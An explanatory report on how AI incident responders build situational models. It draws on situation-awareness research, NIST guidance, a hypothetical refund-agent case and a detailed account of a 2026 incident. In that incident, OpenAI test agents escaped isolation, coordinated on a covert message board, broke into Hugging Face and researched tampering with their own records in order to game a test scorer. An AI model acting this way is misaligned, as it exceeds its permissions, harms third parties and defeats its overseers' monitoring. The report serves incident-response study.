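# Situational models and forecasting during AI incident response

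## What responders need to know during an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's use, failure or unauthorised action causes harm or a serious risk of it. Responders work to understand the incident and to limit or repair the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes this work as operational and real-time, often done under heavy time pressure and uncertainty (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). The developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead. Outside lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies may join them.

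Responders arrive at different times and have different records. To act together, they need shared answers to six questions: what happened, what it has affected, whether it is continuing, what caused it, what will happen next, and how sure they are of each answer. The situational model is their current set of answers, with the uncertainty of each written beside it.

An invented case shows what one looks like. An online retailer has given an AI agent (a model that can take actions through software as well as write text) the power to pay refunds to customers. At six in the morning an automatic monitor flags that the agent has paid 340 refunds since midnight, against about 20 on an ordinary night. By seven, the retailer's responders might have written this:

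| Question | Answer at 7 a.m. | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The agent paid 340 refunds between midnight and 6 a.m. | High: payment records and the agent's logs agree |
| What has it affected? | This retailer has lost about £14,000. Other companies that use the same model: unknown | High for the money; no evidence on the rest |
| Is it continuing? | Yes, at nearly 60 refunds an hour | High |
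| What caused it? | Either customers are copying a message that tricks the agent, or last night's model update changed its behaviour | Low: both explanations fit |
| What comes next? | Fast growth through the morning if customers are copying; a roughly steady rate if the update is to blame | Low: it depends on the cause |

The forecast in the bottom row depends mainly on a diagnosis that is still unconfirmed. If a responder recorded only the more likely cause, the next shift would not know that the forecast assumes this cause is correct.

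The monitor's six o'clock alert contained much less information than this. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. People often need further analysis to tell whether a harmful event amounts to an incident. An alert marks an event that matched a rule. The retailer might have announced a product recall at midnight, in which case the system would have been working properly when it issued 340 refunds.

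Responders have to act long before a root-cause report is ready, because investigators need time to test each step in the sequence of events after it has ended. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if a reporting deadline assumes a completed root-cause analysis, companies will either file premature, unreliable reports or carry an unrealistic burden. The Forum's members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in looser deadlines, but the table above supports the warning. At seven in the morning, responders can accurately list only two competing explanations for the cause.

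A risk assessment made before deployment covers a class of possible events. The retailer may well have listed improper refunds as a risk and capped the size of each payment. That document would help responders decide where to look first. It could also mislead them, because one of its assumptions, such as that the cap works, may be what failed.

### Endsley's three levels, and the dispute over them

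Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with complex machines, developed the best-known account of what it takes to follow a changing situation. She calls this situation awareness and divides it into perception, comprehension and projection.

At the level of perception, the retailer's responders notice the relevant facts: the 340 payments, the hour they began, and the model update the evening before. At the level of comprehension, they work out what those facts mean together. If they open the customers' messages and find the same odd sentence in most of them, it looks much more likely that customers are copying the sentence than that the update is faulty. At the level of projection, they use that understanding to forecast what could happen next. If someone has posted the sentence on a public forum, the number of payments could reach thousands by noon unless the retailer withdraws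 the agent's permission to make them. Separating the levels is useful partly because mistakes at each one need different fixes. A team that never opened the messages needs better access to evidence, while a team that read them and still blamed the update needs to test its explanation against a rival.

Critics have attacked the concept of situation awareness for thirty years. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted it as a description of a phenomenon but cautioned against treating it as a cause, because the reasoning becomes circular. A team is said to have missed messages because it lost situation awareness, and the evidence that it lost situation awareness is that it missed the messages. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticized common-sense explanations of this type more broadly. They argued that such explanations replace one label with another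 instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no observation can prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Their worked example was the complacency of people who supervise automated systems, but Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, recount that the criticism also covered loss of situation awareness.

Dekker (2015) later added a moral complaint in *The danger of losing situation awareness*. He argues that the phrase "loss of situation awareness" records only the gap between what an investigator knows now and what the operator knew then, which anyone can find in hindsight. He reports that 85 per cent of the Australian air-safety investigator's reports in 1996 referred to such a loss, and he describes a criminal trial in which the prosecution used the phrase as evidence of negligence.

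Defenders reply that researchers can measure situation awareness separately from results, which would answer the charge of circularity. An experimenter can pause a flight simulator, ask the pilot where the other aircraft are, and only afterwards see how well the pilot flies. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens make this case against Dekker and Hollnagel in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. They cite many studies that use behavioural, physiological and subjective measures, and they reject the claim that the idea is unfalsifiable. Endsley argues in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that the critics have misread her model.

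*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, gives the defenders some support. It found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Researchers dispute how strong the link is. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticised an earlier synthesis by Endsley for using statistical significance to select and score its results, which inflates the apparent effect. The association also doesn't establish that situation awareness improves performance, since skilled operators may simply do better on both measures.

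The defenders' reply seems right for laboratory studies, where someone measures situation awareness before the outcome is known. The reply is much weaker for accident reports, where nobody measured it at the time, and a review of an AI incident is much more like an accident report than a simulator study. So the three levels are a good checklist for what an account should contain, but "the team lost situation awareness" is a poor explanation of why a response went wrong.

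A written, dated situational model also partly addresses the critics' concerns. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to put less weight on inferred states of mind and more on observable performance. A reviewer can compare the seven o'clock table with the records the team could open at that time, without guessing what anyone was thinking. The document also suits teams. In the debate that Carsten and Vanderhaegen introduce, Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton propose studying awareness as something distributed over all the people and equipment in a system. That description is almost literally true of an AI incident, because no single responder sees all the evidence.

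### What AI responders inherit

Two older fields have already worked out how to run a response while the facts are still coming in.

Emergency management contributes a way to organise people. Fire agencies in California developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s, after wildfires in which crews from different agencies lacked a common chain of command and vocabulary. The system gives every incident, large or small, one temporary organisation, led by a single commander or, where several agencies hold legal authority, a small joint command. Below the commander, separate sections handle operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. Each person answers to one supervisor, and everyone uses the same terms. The operations section fights the fire, while a separate situation unit within the planning section keeps track of where it is. The planning section also helps the commander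 reset objectives at fixed intervals called operational periods.

In computer security, NIST's 2012 guide, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 2, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, whose lessons informed the next round of preparation. Revision 3, released on 3 April 2025, replaces this cycle (NIST, 2025). Nelson and colleagues explain that the cycle suited a period when incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Incidents now occur often, and recovery can take weeks or months.

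Revision 3 therefore spreads the work over the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the ongoing work of setting policy, understanding risks and maintaining safeguards, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons from every function feed into improvement continuously, and responders should often share them immediately rather than wait for recovery to finish. Nelson and colleagues no longer describe how to carry out each activity, because the details change too often and vary too much for a fixed document. Revision 3 lists outcomes to achieve, so a company that adopts it must look elsewhere for methods of analysis.

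AI responders already draw on incident response practices from other fields, at least in published work. The Frontier Model Forum advises institutions to build on the staff and practices they already have for incidents outside AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) maps the steps of responding to catastrophic AI incidents onto the four incident response phases that NIST set out in 2012 and dropped in 2025.

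Revision 3 is an imperfect fit for AI incidents, though, because it covers only adverse cybersecurity events, and every incident in its opening list of examples involves an attacker. NIST's definition requires danger to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or a breach of law or of security or acceptable-use policy. An AI medical assistant that gives thousands of patients slightly wrong doses may expose no data and break no security rule, so a security team that follows the definition closely might never open a case.

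### Misuse, deployment failure and unauthorised action

Responders to an AI incident have to consider three kinds of event, and the refund case could turn out to be any of them.

Misuse means that people use a working system to do harm. The customers who copy the trick sentence are misusing the agent. As more serious cases, the Frontier Model Forum names misuse in the biological and cyber domains. Misuse is often hard to detect because the activity runs through several companies. The retailer sees refunds, the AI developer may see the conversations, and a payment firm sees where the money went, so a careful fraudster can make each part look ordinary. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may notice malicious activity sooner than any single customer, because it can correlate events across all of them. The developer of the refund model, for example, might spot the same sentence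 arriving at ten retailers in one night. Whether it may tell them depends partly on its contracts, which can restrict what it shares with other customers about one customer's incident.

In a deployment failure, nobody intends harm and the system stays within its permissions, but it does its job badly. For example, an update might lead an agent to misread the refund policy. These failures can be hard to reproduce because a language model's output can vary from run to run. The software usually picks each next word partly at random from the options the model rates as likely. A responder who replays a suspicious conversation once and gets a correct answer has therefore learned little. If the fault appears in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* replays all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears in 2 per cent of runs, the chance of fifty clean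 replays in a row is about 36 per cent. The responder would need 149 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, assuming the replays reproduce the original conditions.

When developers run many copies of one model for many customers, a fault is harder for any one customer to notice. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 will occur about 100 times a day across a million daily conversations. If those conversations are spread across a hundred companies, each company will see about one odd case a day and probably dismiss it.

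The third possibility is that an AI agent does something nobody authorised. Suppose the retailer told its agent to settle complaints quickly, and the agent raised its own payment limit to do so. If many copies of the agent are running, each has its own instructions, history and permissions. Responders who know which model acted still need to find out which copy it was and what it could access, and stopping that copy may leave others running. Speed makes this harder. Gruetzemacher describes groups of agents that interact too fast for people to oversee them effectively, and notes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. An account that takes an hour to write may therefore be out of date by the time it is finished.

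What responders should do depends on the kind of event they face. Gruetzemacher considers only extreme cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible, and divides the costly ones into accidental and adversarial. For accidents, where the danger ends once someone breaks the link between the interacting systems, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like the trading halts on stock exchanges. Against an AI system that works to undermine human control, Gruetzemacher recommends a planned escalation that responders keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because such a system might leave dormant copies behind. A quiet network is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the system is adversarial. Yet Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework and argues that response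 should work even where they work poorly. That is plausible for a circuit-breaker that trips automatically, but less so for the choice between the two strategies, since somebody has to judge whether the system is an adversary.

Responders may not know at the start what kind of incident they face, and some incidents combine two kinds. For example, a stranger can hide instructions in a web page that an agent later reads and obeys, which is both misuse by a person and unauthorised action by an agent. The victim also doesn't always know who or what is attacking. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack in July 2026, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The kind of incident therefore belongs in the situational model as a hypothesis with a stated confidence. It also affects which containment (action that stops an incident from spreading)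 makes sense while the question is open. In the refund case, banning the customers' accounts would help only against misuse. Reversing the update would not address copied messages, and might leave in place a payment limit that the agent had raised. Cutting the agent off from the payment system, with a control that the agent cannot change, would stop the losses under all three explanations, but honest customers would have to wait for their money.

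## How investigators' understanding changed in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI staff had first seen related behaviour in late May. But the two companies did not realise they were investigating the same incident until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

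The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes a task by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its usual cyber safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these may have no solution. Agents that got stuck, first in training runs and later in ExploitGym, left notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI calls this improvised channel the message board.

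The table below tracks what the responders understood as the incident unfolded. Its OpenAI entries come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post OpenAI published the same day. Hugging Face's view in mid-July comes from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Evidence at the time | What responders believed | What they did | What emerged later |
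|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Staff did not grasp what this meant for containment | The news did not reach the leaders of the July response | Agents had been posting messages since 12 May |
| 27 June | An alert for network scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that used the message board | The run did not need to stop | On-call staff advised letting it continue | Agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before |
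| 4–5 July | The package service failed; responders then found an unauthorised account and other changes | Someone or something had compromised one service | Took it offline, kept its storage, revoked credentials and rebuilt it | Responders' leaders did not know about the message board |
| 7 July | Repairs in place | The problem was fixed | Resumed cyber evaluations | Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, with a new message board |
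| 13–16 July | Hugging Face had linked security alerts and a log of more than 17,000 actions | An autonomous agent system had attacked, using an unknown model | Removed the attacker, replaced credentials, told law enforcement and published a notice | The agents were OpenAI's |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's notice | OpenAI might be an affected customer | OpenAI asked whether the breach had touched its data | OpenAI's own agents had caused the breach |
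| 19 July | An alert for unusual activity around the package service | An ExploitGym run was misbehaving, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face | Began stopping the runs | This activity was separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Matching credentials, hostname and storage account | The two companies were probably investigating one incident | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation | Further analysis confirmed the match |
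| 21 July | Preliminary findings | Two models had broken in to get test answers | OpenAI disclosed its part | OpenAI corrected its description of one model, and outside researchers revised the motive |
| 23–29 July | Reports that every workload using the research model's family had stopped | The family was no longer running | Locked down the models' files | Staff found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July |

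### How fast the agents moved

An agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI's log of events. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrative access across several of the server clusters that run Hugging Face's services. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July. OpenAI recognised its part in the attack a week after that.

Much of the activity had died down before Hugging Face acted. Three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The eleven agents they ranked as the main coordinators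 had all stopped by early that day. The researchers suspect that some outside process killed the runs, but they don't know what it was. Crediting Hugging Face's lock-out with the whole fall in activity would therefore have overestimated how well it worked.

OpenAI's responders also lagged the agents on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets (keys, passwords and similar data) from an OpenAI store, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

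### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face said that correlating several signals had exposed the compromise. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a technology firm's summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, explains that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face neither connected them nor raised their priority enough to recognise them as one attack while it was under way. The two accounts are consistent if the correlation worked but came late.

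OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, after learning of the breach, to ask as a customer whether the attacker had reached its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July, in a chronology built from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

That question assumed that the attacker was an outsider. Hugging Face had described an autonomous system that seemed to be built on a security-research tool, and OpenAI had restarted large security tests with autonomous agents nine days before that description appeared. The connection is easy to see now, but seeing it on 17 July required knowing about both the restarted tests and the agents' earlier breaches of isolation. The people leading OpenAI's response did not know all of that history.

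The alert of 19 July led OpenAI to look more closely at ExploitGym. Responders found that agents had been storing files in an outside account, and on 20 July they discovered Hugging Face credentials among those files. They wrote to Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It added that it had also come across the hostname of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account in its investigation.

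The matching credentials alone left some doubt, since several attackers can hold the same stolen credential. The hostname was much stronger evidence of a connection, because it belonged to a service that OpenAI ran internally. The storage account was a third link between the two sets of records, and by the end of the exchange, coincidence was a poor explanation for the matches.

The companies were also somewhat lucky. OpenAI found the link because its agents had attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, in activity that played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and because its responders then asked another company to replace some credentials. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate for the 19 July alert, but readers could easily think OpenAI had detected the Hugging Face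 intrusion by itself, which it had not.

### Who was running the agents

On 16 July, Hugging Face said it did not know which model the attacker had used. It said the attacker might have jailbroken a hosted model, meaning tricked it into ignoring its safety rules, or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider's restrictions.

Under both possibilities, an outsider had obtained a model and used it to attack. But OpenAI was running the agents itself, and no person had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's first guess was close for the roughly 5 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues attribute to GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted model that OpenAI sells. However, nobody had jailbroken it; OpenAI had switched off the relevant safeguards for the test. The other 95 per cent or so ran on a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used.

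*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which shows that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to hold challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. An ordinary thief would have little use for those. Opening them is odd under both of Hugging Face's possibilities, but a developer's own test would have explained it. If Hugging Face's staff already knew on 16 July what the datasets contained, they had a good clue that the attacker was taking a test.

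The mistaken assumption probably did little harm inside Hugging Face, where staff needed to fix the vulnerabilities, rebuild servers and replace credentials no matter who was responsible. The assumption mattered more at OpenAI, where the evaluation kept running as long as nobody suspected it.

OpenAI then changed its description of the source as well. On 21 July it named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The term "pre-release" suggested that customers might soon get the model that drove the attack, but a week later OpenAI corrected the description, saying the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI's technical report added that in one of the runs that compromised its infrastructure on 19 July, agents based on another internal model had reused material left behind by earlier agents. Responders who stopped only the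 two models named in the first disclosure would have left that one running.

Investigators' understanding of how many agents were involved also changed. Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout to "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

The last correction concerned containment. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. On 29 July, it found and stopped one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which meant the staff report had been wrong for six days. OpenAI describes this checkpoint as low-traffic, which may be why nobody had noticed it.

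### What the agents were trying to get

In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI first explained that the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions, and described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Hugging Face reached the same conclusion in its timeline of 27 July. As Schneier quotes it, the company believed that the agent had meant to steal the solutions rather than solve the challenge.

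Wijk and colleagues came to a different view in August. Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any of their tasks. They did not submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym research paper. They concluded from it that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them if they had not obtained the flag through the intended weakness. They did not know how the scorer worked, and hoped to find out from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

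They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Wijk and colleagues infer the agents' motive from aims the agents stated in their written reasoning and messages. Hugging Face could see the agents downloading test datasets, which fits a search for answers and a search for clues about the scorer equally well. Wijk and colleagues had evidence to distinguish between the two, in about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Their conclusion is still tentative. They write that the attack "seemed" to have this motive, and they relied heavily on AI systems to read the records. Not every agent had quite the same aim. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's servers might themselves run the test targets.

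OpenAI has only partly adopted the revision. Its technical report still says the agents looked for solutions online in order to cheat. Its post from the same day repeats this but adds that most agents already had the correct flag and that, in many cases, their beliefs about the scorer kept them attacking Hugging Face for days afterwards. The revised motive seems better supported for the large, coordinated attack, but "looking for answers" may still fairly describe some earlier searches, before the agents had worked out the flags.

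What responders should expect next depends on which motive the agents have. Agents that want answers have a reason to stop once they find them, and Hugging Face could have removed the temptation by removing the datasets. Agents that want to understand a scorer have a reason to continue even after finding every answer, to search anywhere that might hold records of scored runs, and to tamper with the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found the agents researching such tampering at length. A response team that relied on the July explanation could have relaxed too early.

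Outsiders asked about the model's motive from the start. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported calls for more information, including an account of how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists the day before that the company was still investigating.

### What OpenAI staff had already seen

The most serious revision concerned what OpenAI itself had known. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. A month later, responders to the network-scanning alert traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. They found that its agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

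Eight days after that advice, the leaders handling the July outage did not know that the message board existed. They saw a service with an unauthorised administrator account and unauthorised changes to its settings, and they treated it like a hacked server. Staff removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable routes, told the service's vendor about the flaw and switched to a rebuilt copy. Rebuilding the service erased the message board as a side effect.

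OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The fix seemed to hold at first. The company's log records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and that afternoon one of them posted the first message on a new board.

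If investigators had known about the message board, the repair would have looked much less complete to them. Closing a flaw may be enough when only one agent has found it, but these agents were passing discoveries to each other. OpenAI also notes that the research agents behind the new board had trained during the weeks when the old one was in use. New credentials and a clean server could not remove a habit the model had learned in training.

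OpenAI's post explains the leaders' ignorance by pointing to the late-May sighting, which came from a team it does not name. The technical report makes their ignorance harder to excuse, because it shows that the incident responders, who needed the information, had already found the message board themselves on 27 June.

The public learned this in stages. OpenAI's 21 July disclosure began with the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident. The Black Hat talk in early August added the message board and the July outage. Willison's chronology of that talk mentions neither the late-May sighting nor the 27 June advice, both of which OpenAI described on 26 August.

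### Missing, unshared and misread evidence

Some of the evidence that responders needed did not exist or was out of their reach. OpenAI has software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI also says that it used hindsight during the investigation to make its monitoring better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. A monitor running in early July could not have had those improvements. Hugging Face could not see what was happening inside OpenAI. It reconstructed much of the attack from logs on an outside server, which it recovered only while it was driving the agents out.

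Other evidence existed but was not passed on, most clearly the May and June sightings. Hugging Face may also have had such evidence. If its investigators already had OpenAI's hostname in their records when OpenAI wrote to them on 17 July, they could have asked about it in their reply. That would have connected the two investigations about three days sooner, possibly before the agents took over an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July.

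Responders also misjudged evidence they already had. Hugging Face gave its alerts too low a priority, and OpenAI took a successful repair as a sign that the wider problem was over. On 27 June, on-call staff correctly identified the test, the message board and the stepping stone but underestimated how much these mattered. More telemetry (the records that systems produce automatically) would not obviously have changed their advice, but a second opinion might have. If the on-call staff had passed their findings to the people who later handled the outage, those people could have corrected the mistake before tests resumed.

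### How much hindsight excuses

OpenAI assessed its own response in a technical report and a post published on the same day, and the post is more critical. In the report, OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In the post, it says they "should have", and admits that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

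OpenAI's critics have mostly focused on its responsibility for what happened. Schneier, a security specialist, asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris Worm, another experiment that escaped its laboratory. He adds that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cites a Reuters report that the agent was not identified as the attacker for about a week, and treats this as a reason to question OpenAI's control of its systems. An appeal to hindsight does not answer these criticisms, because a company can be responsible for damage that its staff did not foresee.

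Dekker's objection to hindsight in accident reports means that the staff should be judged by what they could have concluded from the records they had on the day. By that standard, the July leaders judged fairly well as individuals, since nobody had told them about the message board. The staff who wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July also judged fairly well.

The advice of 27 June was less justified by what responders knew at the time. They could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but they knew that agents in an isolated test were communicating with each other and working their way into other parts of the network. This was evidence that the isolation had failed, and OpenAI had accepted the risk of running these models without their usual safeguards partly because the test environment was isolated. Responders could have drawn that conclusion without knowing what would happen in July.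 The same is true of the forbidden internet access in late May.

The on-call staff's advice is partly defensible. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as a common problem in training and testing. People who see it constantly will get used to it, and a fair review of their advice would have to consider how many similar alerts had proved harmless. Stopping that one run might not have prevented the intrusion, given what the models were learning in training. OpenAI had a better opportunity to prevent it on 7 July. By then it had interrupted the tests and opened a security investigation, and people inside the company knew that the agents were cooperating. It seems OpenAI should have decided differently then.

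This judgement depends on OpenAI's account of who knew what, because the METR and Redwood researchers did not examine how the company responded. OpenAI said on 26 August that it was still reviewing its response.

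## Finding the evidence and getting access to it

OpenAI and Hugging Face each needed some of the other's records before they could tell that they were investigating the same attack. Responders to other AI incidents will often face the same problem, because several organisations hold the evidence and some of it is quickly lost.

The table below covers the main kinds of evidence, starting with those closest to the model. A transcript is the record of one AI run, with its inputs, outputs, tool calls (commands the AI sends to other software) and sometimes the AI's written reasoning. A safety classifier is an automatic filter that labels text or actions as harmful. Threat intelligence is information that security firms and government agencies collect about attackers. The delays in the table are rough estimates and assume that somebody kept the record.

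| Evidence | What it can show | How late it arrives | What it misses | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model inputs and outputs | What someone asked and what the model answered | Almost at once | What people or software did with the answer | The developer; the business using the model, if it keeps copies |
| Transcripts and written reasoning | An agent's steps in order, and often its stated aim | Minutes for one, weeks for thousands | Effects on outside systems; aims the agent did not write down | Whoever ran the agent; sometimes only the developer has the full reasoning |
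| Safety-classifier alerts | That text or an action matched a harm the developer expected | Seconds to minutes | New kinds of harm; any run with the classifier off | The developer |
| Account and payment records | Which customer was involved, and which accounts share a card or address | At once inside the developer, days or weeks from a vendor | The person behind a stolen account or false name | The developer, payment firms and other vendors |
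| Model-version and configuration history | Which model, instructions, permissions and safeguards were in use | At once, if staff recorded each change | Changes that bypassed the normal release process | The developer for the model; the business for its own settings |
| Network and cloud logs | Which machines connected, with which credentials, and how much data moved | Seconds for an alert, days for a full reconstruction | Purpose; the content of encrypted traffic | The cloud host and whoever runs the systems |
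| User complaints | Harm that no automatic rule looks for | Hours to weeks | People who never notice the harm, or don't know AI was involved | The business that serves the user |
| Reports from victims | Damage outside the developer's systems | Days to weeks | Which model did it, and who ran it | The victim |
| Public posts and threat intelligence | Whether other people are seeing the same thing | Hours for posts, weeks or months for intelligence | Incidents that nobody discusses; posts may also be false | Anyone for posts; security firms and agencies for intelligence |

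The alerts that reached OpenAI's responders in June and July were ordinary IT alerts. None flagged a misbehaving model, so staff had to connect the alerts to a model manually. OpenAI later ran records from the incident through its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

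Network logs can show which credential was used without showing who used it. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for its package service, so a log entry with that credential could have come from any of them. To find the agent, responders would need something else in the entry, such as the machine's address. The retailer in the refund case would have the same problem if every copy of its agent used one login for the payment system.

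Transcripts can answer more questions, but they take much longer to read. Most of those that the METR and Redwood researchers received were very long, often many millions of tokens (fragments of words). Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to have AI systems go through them. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, which makes it hard for investigators to match an agent's step to a line in a victim's log. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved.

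Evidence held by another company can arrive late even when that company cooperates. In November 2025, an intruder copied data about OpenAI's business customers from Mixpanel, an analytics firm. According to AiNews, Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, 16 days later.

Complaints are slow and unsystematic, but they may be the only sign of a deployment failure. If an AI medical assistant gives slightly wrong doses, a pharmacist may question one before any monitor detects the problem. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes a response framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in which developers combine data from the model with user feedback and treat outside reports of misuse as a possible trigger for action.

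Public statements are often too vague for other companies to use. On 24 July, Fortune noted that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. A company checking whether the same agents had reached its own servers would not have known which days of logs to search.

### Who can see what

Evidence of one attack was spread across several companies, and none of them could have reconstructed the attack from its own records. On 12 July, an agent used a forged Hugging Face token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. OpenAI had the agent's transcript, and Hugging Face could look for the download in its own logs. The agent was working from inside an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, so some of the activity took place on Modal's machines. Agents in the same attack also kept stolen credentials in an account at a fourth company,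 which OpenAI calls Organization 1.

The developer usually has the most evidence. It can read the inputs, outputs, reasoning and account records it has kept for all its customers, along with the history of each model. But it cannot see what a customer's software did with an output, or what happened on a victim's servers.

A business that uses someone else's model is in nearly the opposite position. The retailer can see every refund, every complaint and every instruction it gave its agent, but not what changed in last night's model update or whether other retailers have the same trouble. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in critical infrastructure, where operators depend on AI systems they cannot inspect and have only partial information about events. In its example, an electricity-grid operator uses a vendor's assistant that reads manuals, incident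 tickets and vendor notices. An attacker alters one of those sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe action that looks like normal procedure. If the alteration happened at the vendor, the operator's own logs might record the recommendation but not the alteration. Thapa and colleagues also warn about "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval or logging, which may leave the business with no record that AI was involved.

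A cloud host can see which machines ran, what they connected to and how much data they moved, but it usually can't tell what the activity was for. The agents on Modal had broken into one customer's application, which required no login, and Modal has confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. A customer's application running code looks normal to a host. Hosts may see even less in future if they adopt confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect models and data while they are in use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts, who ranked this technique as the fourth most important priority. It would make a model harder to steal, but it would also leave the host with less evidence to give investigators.

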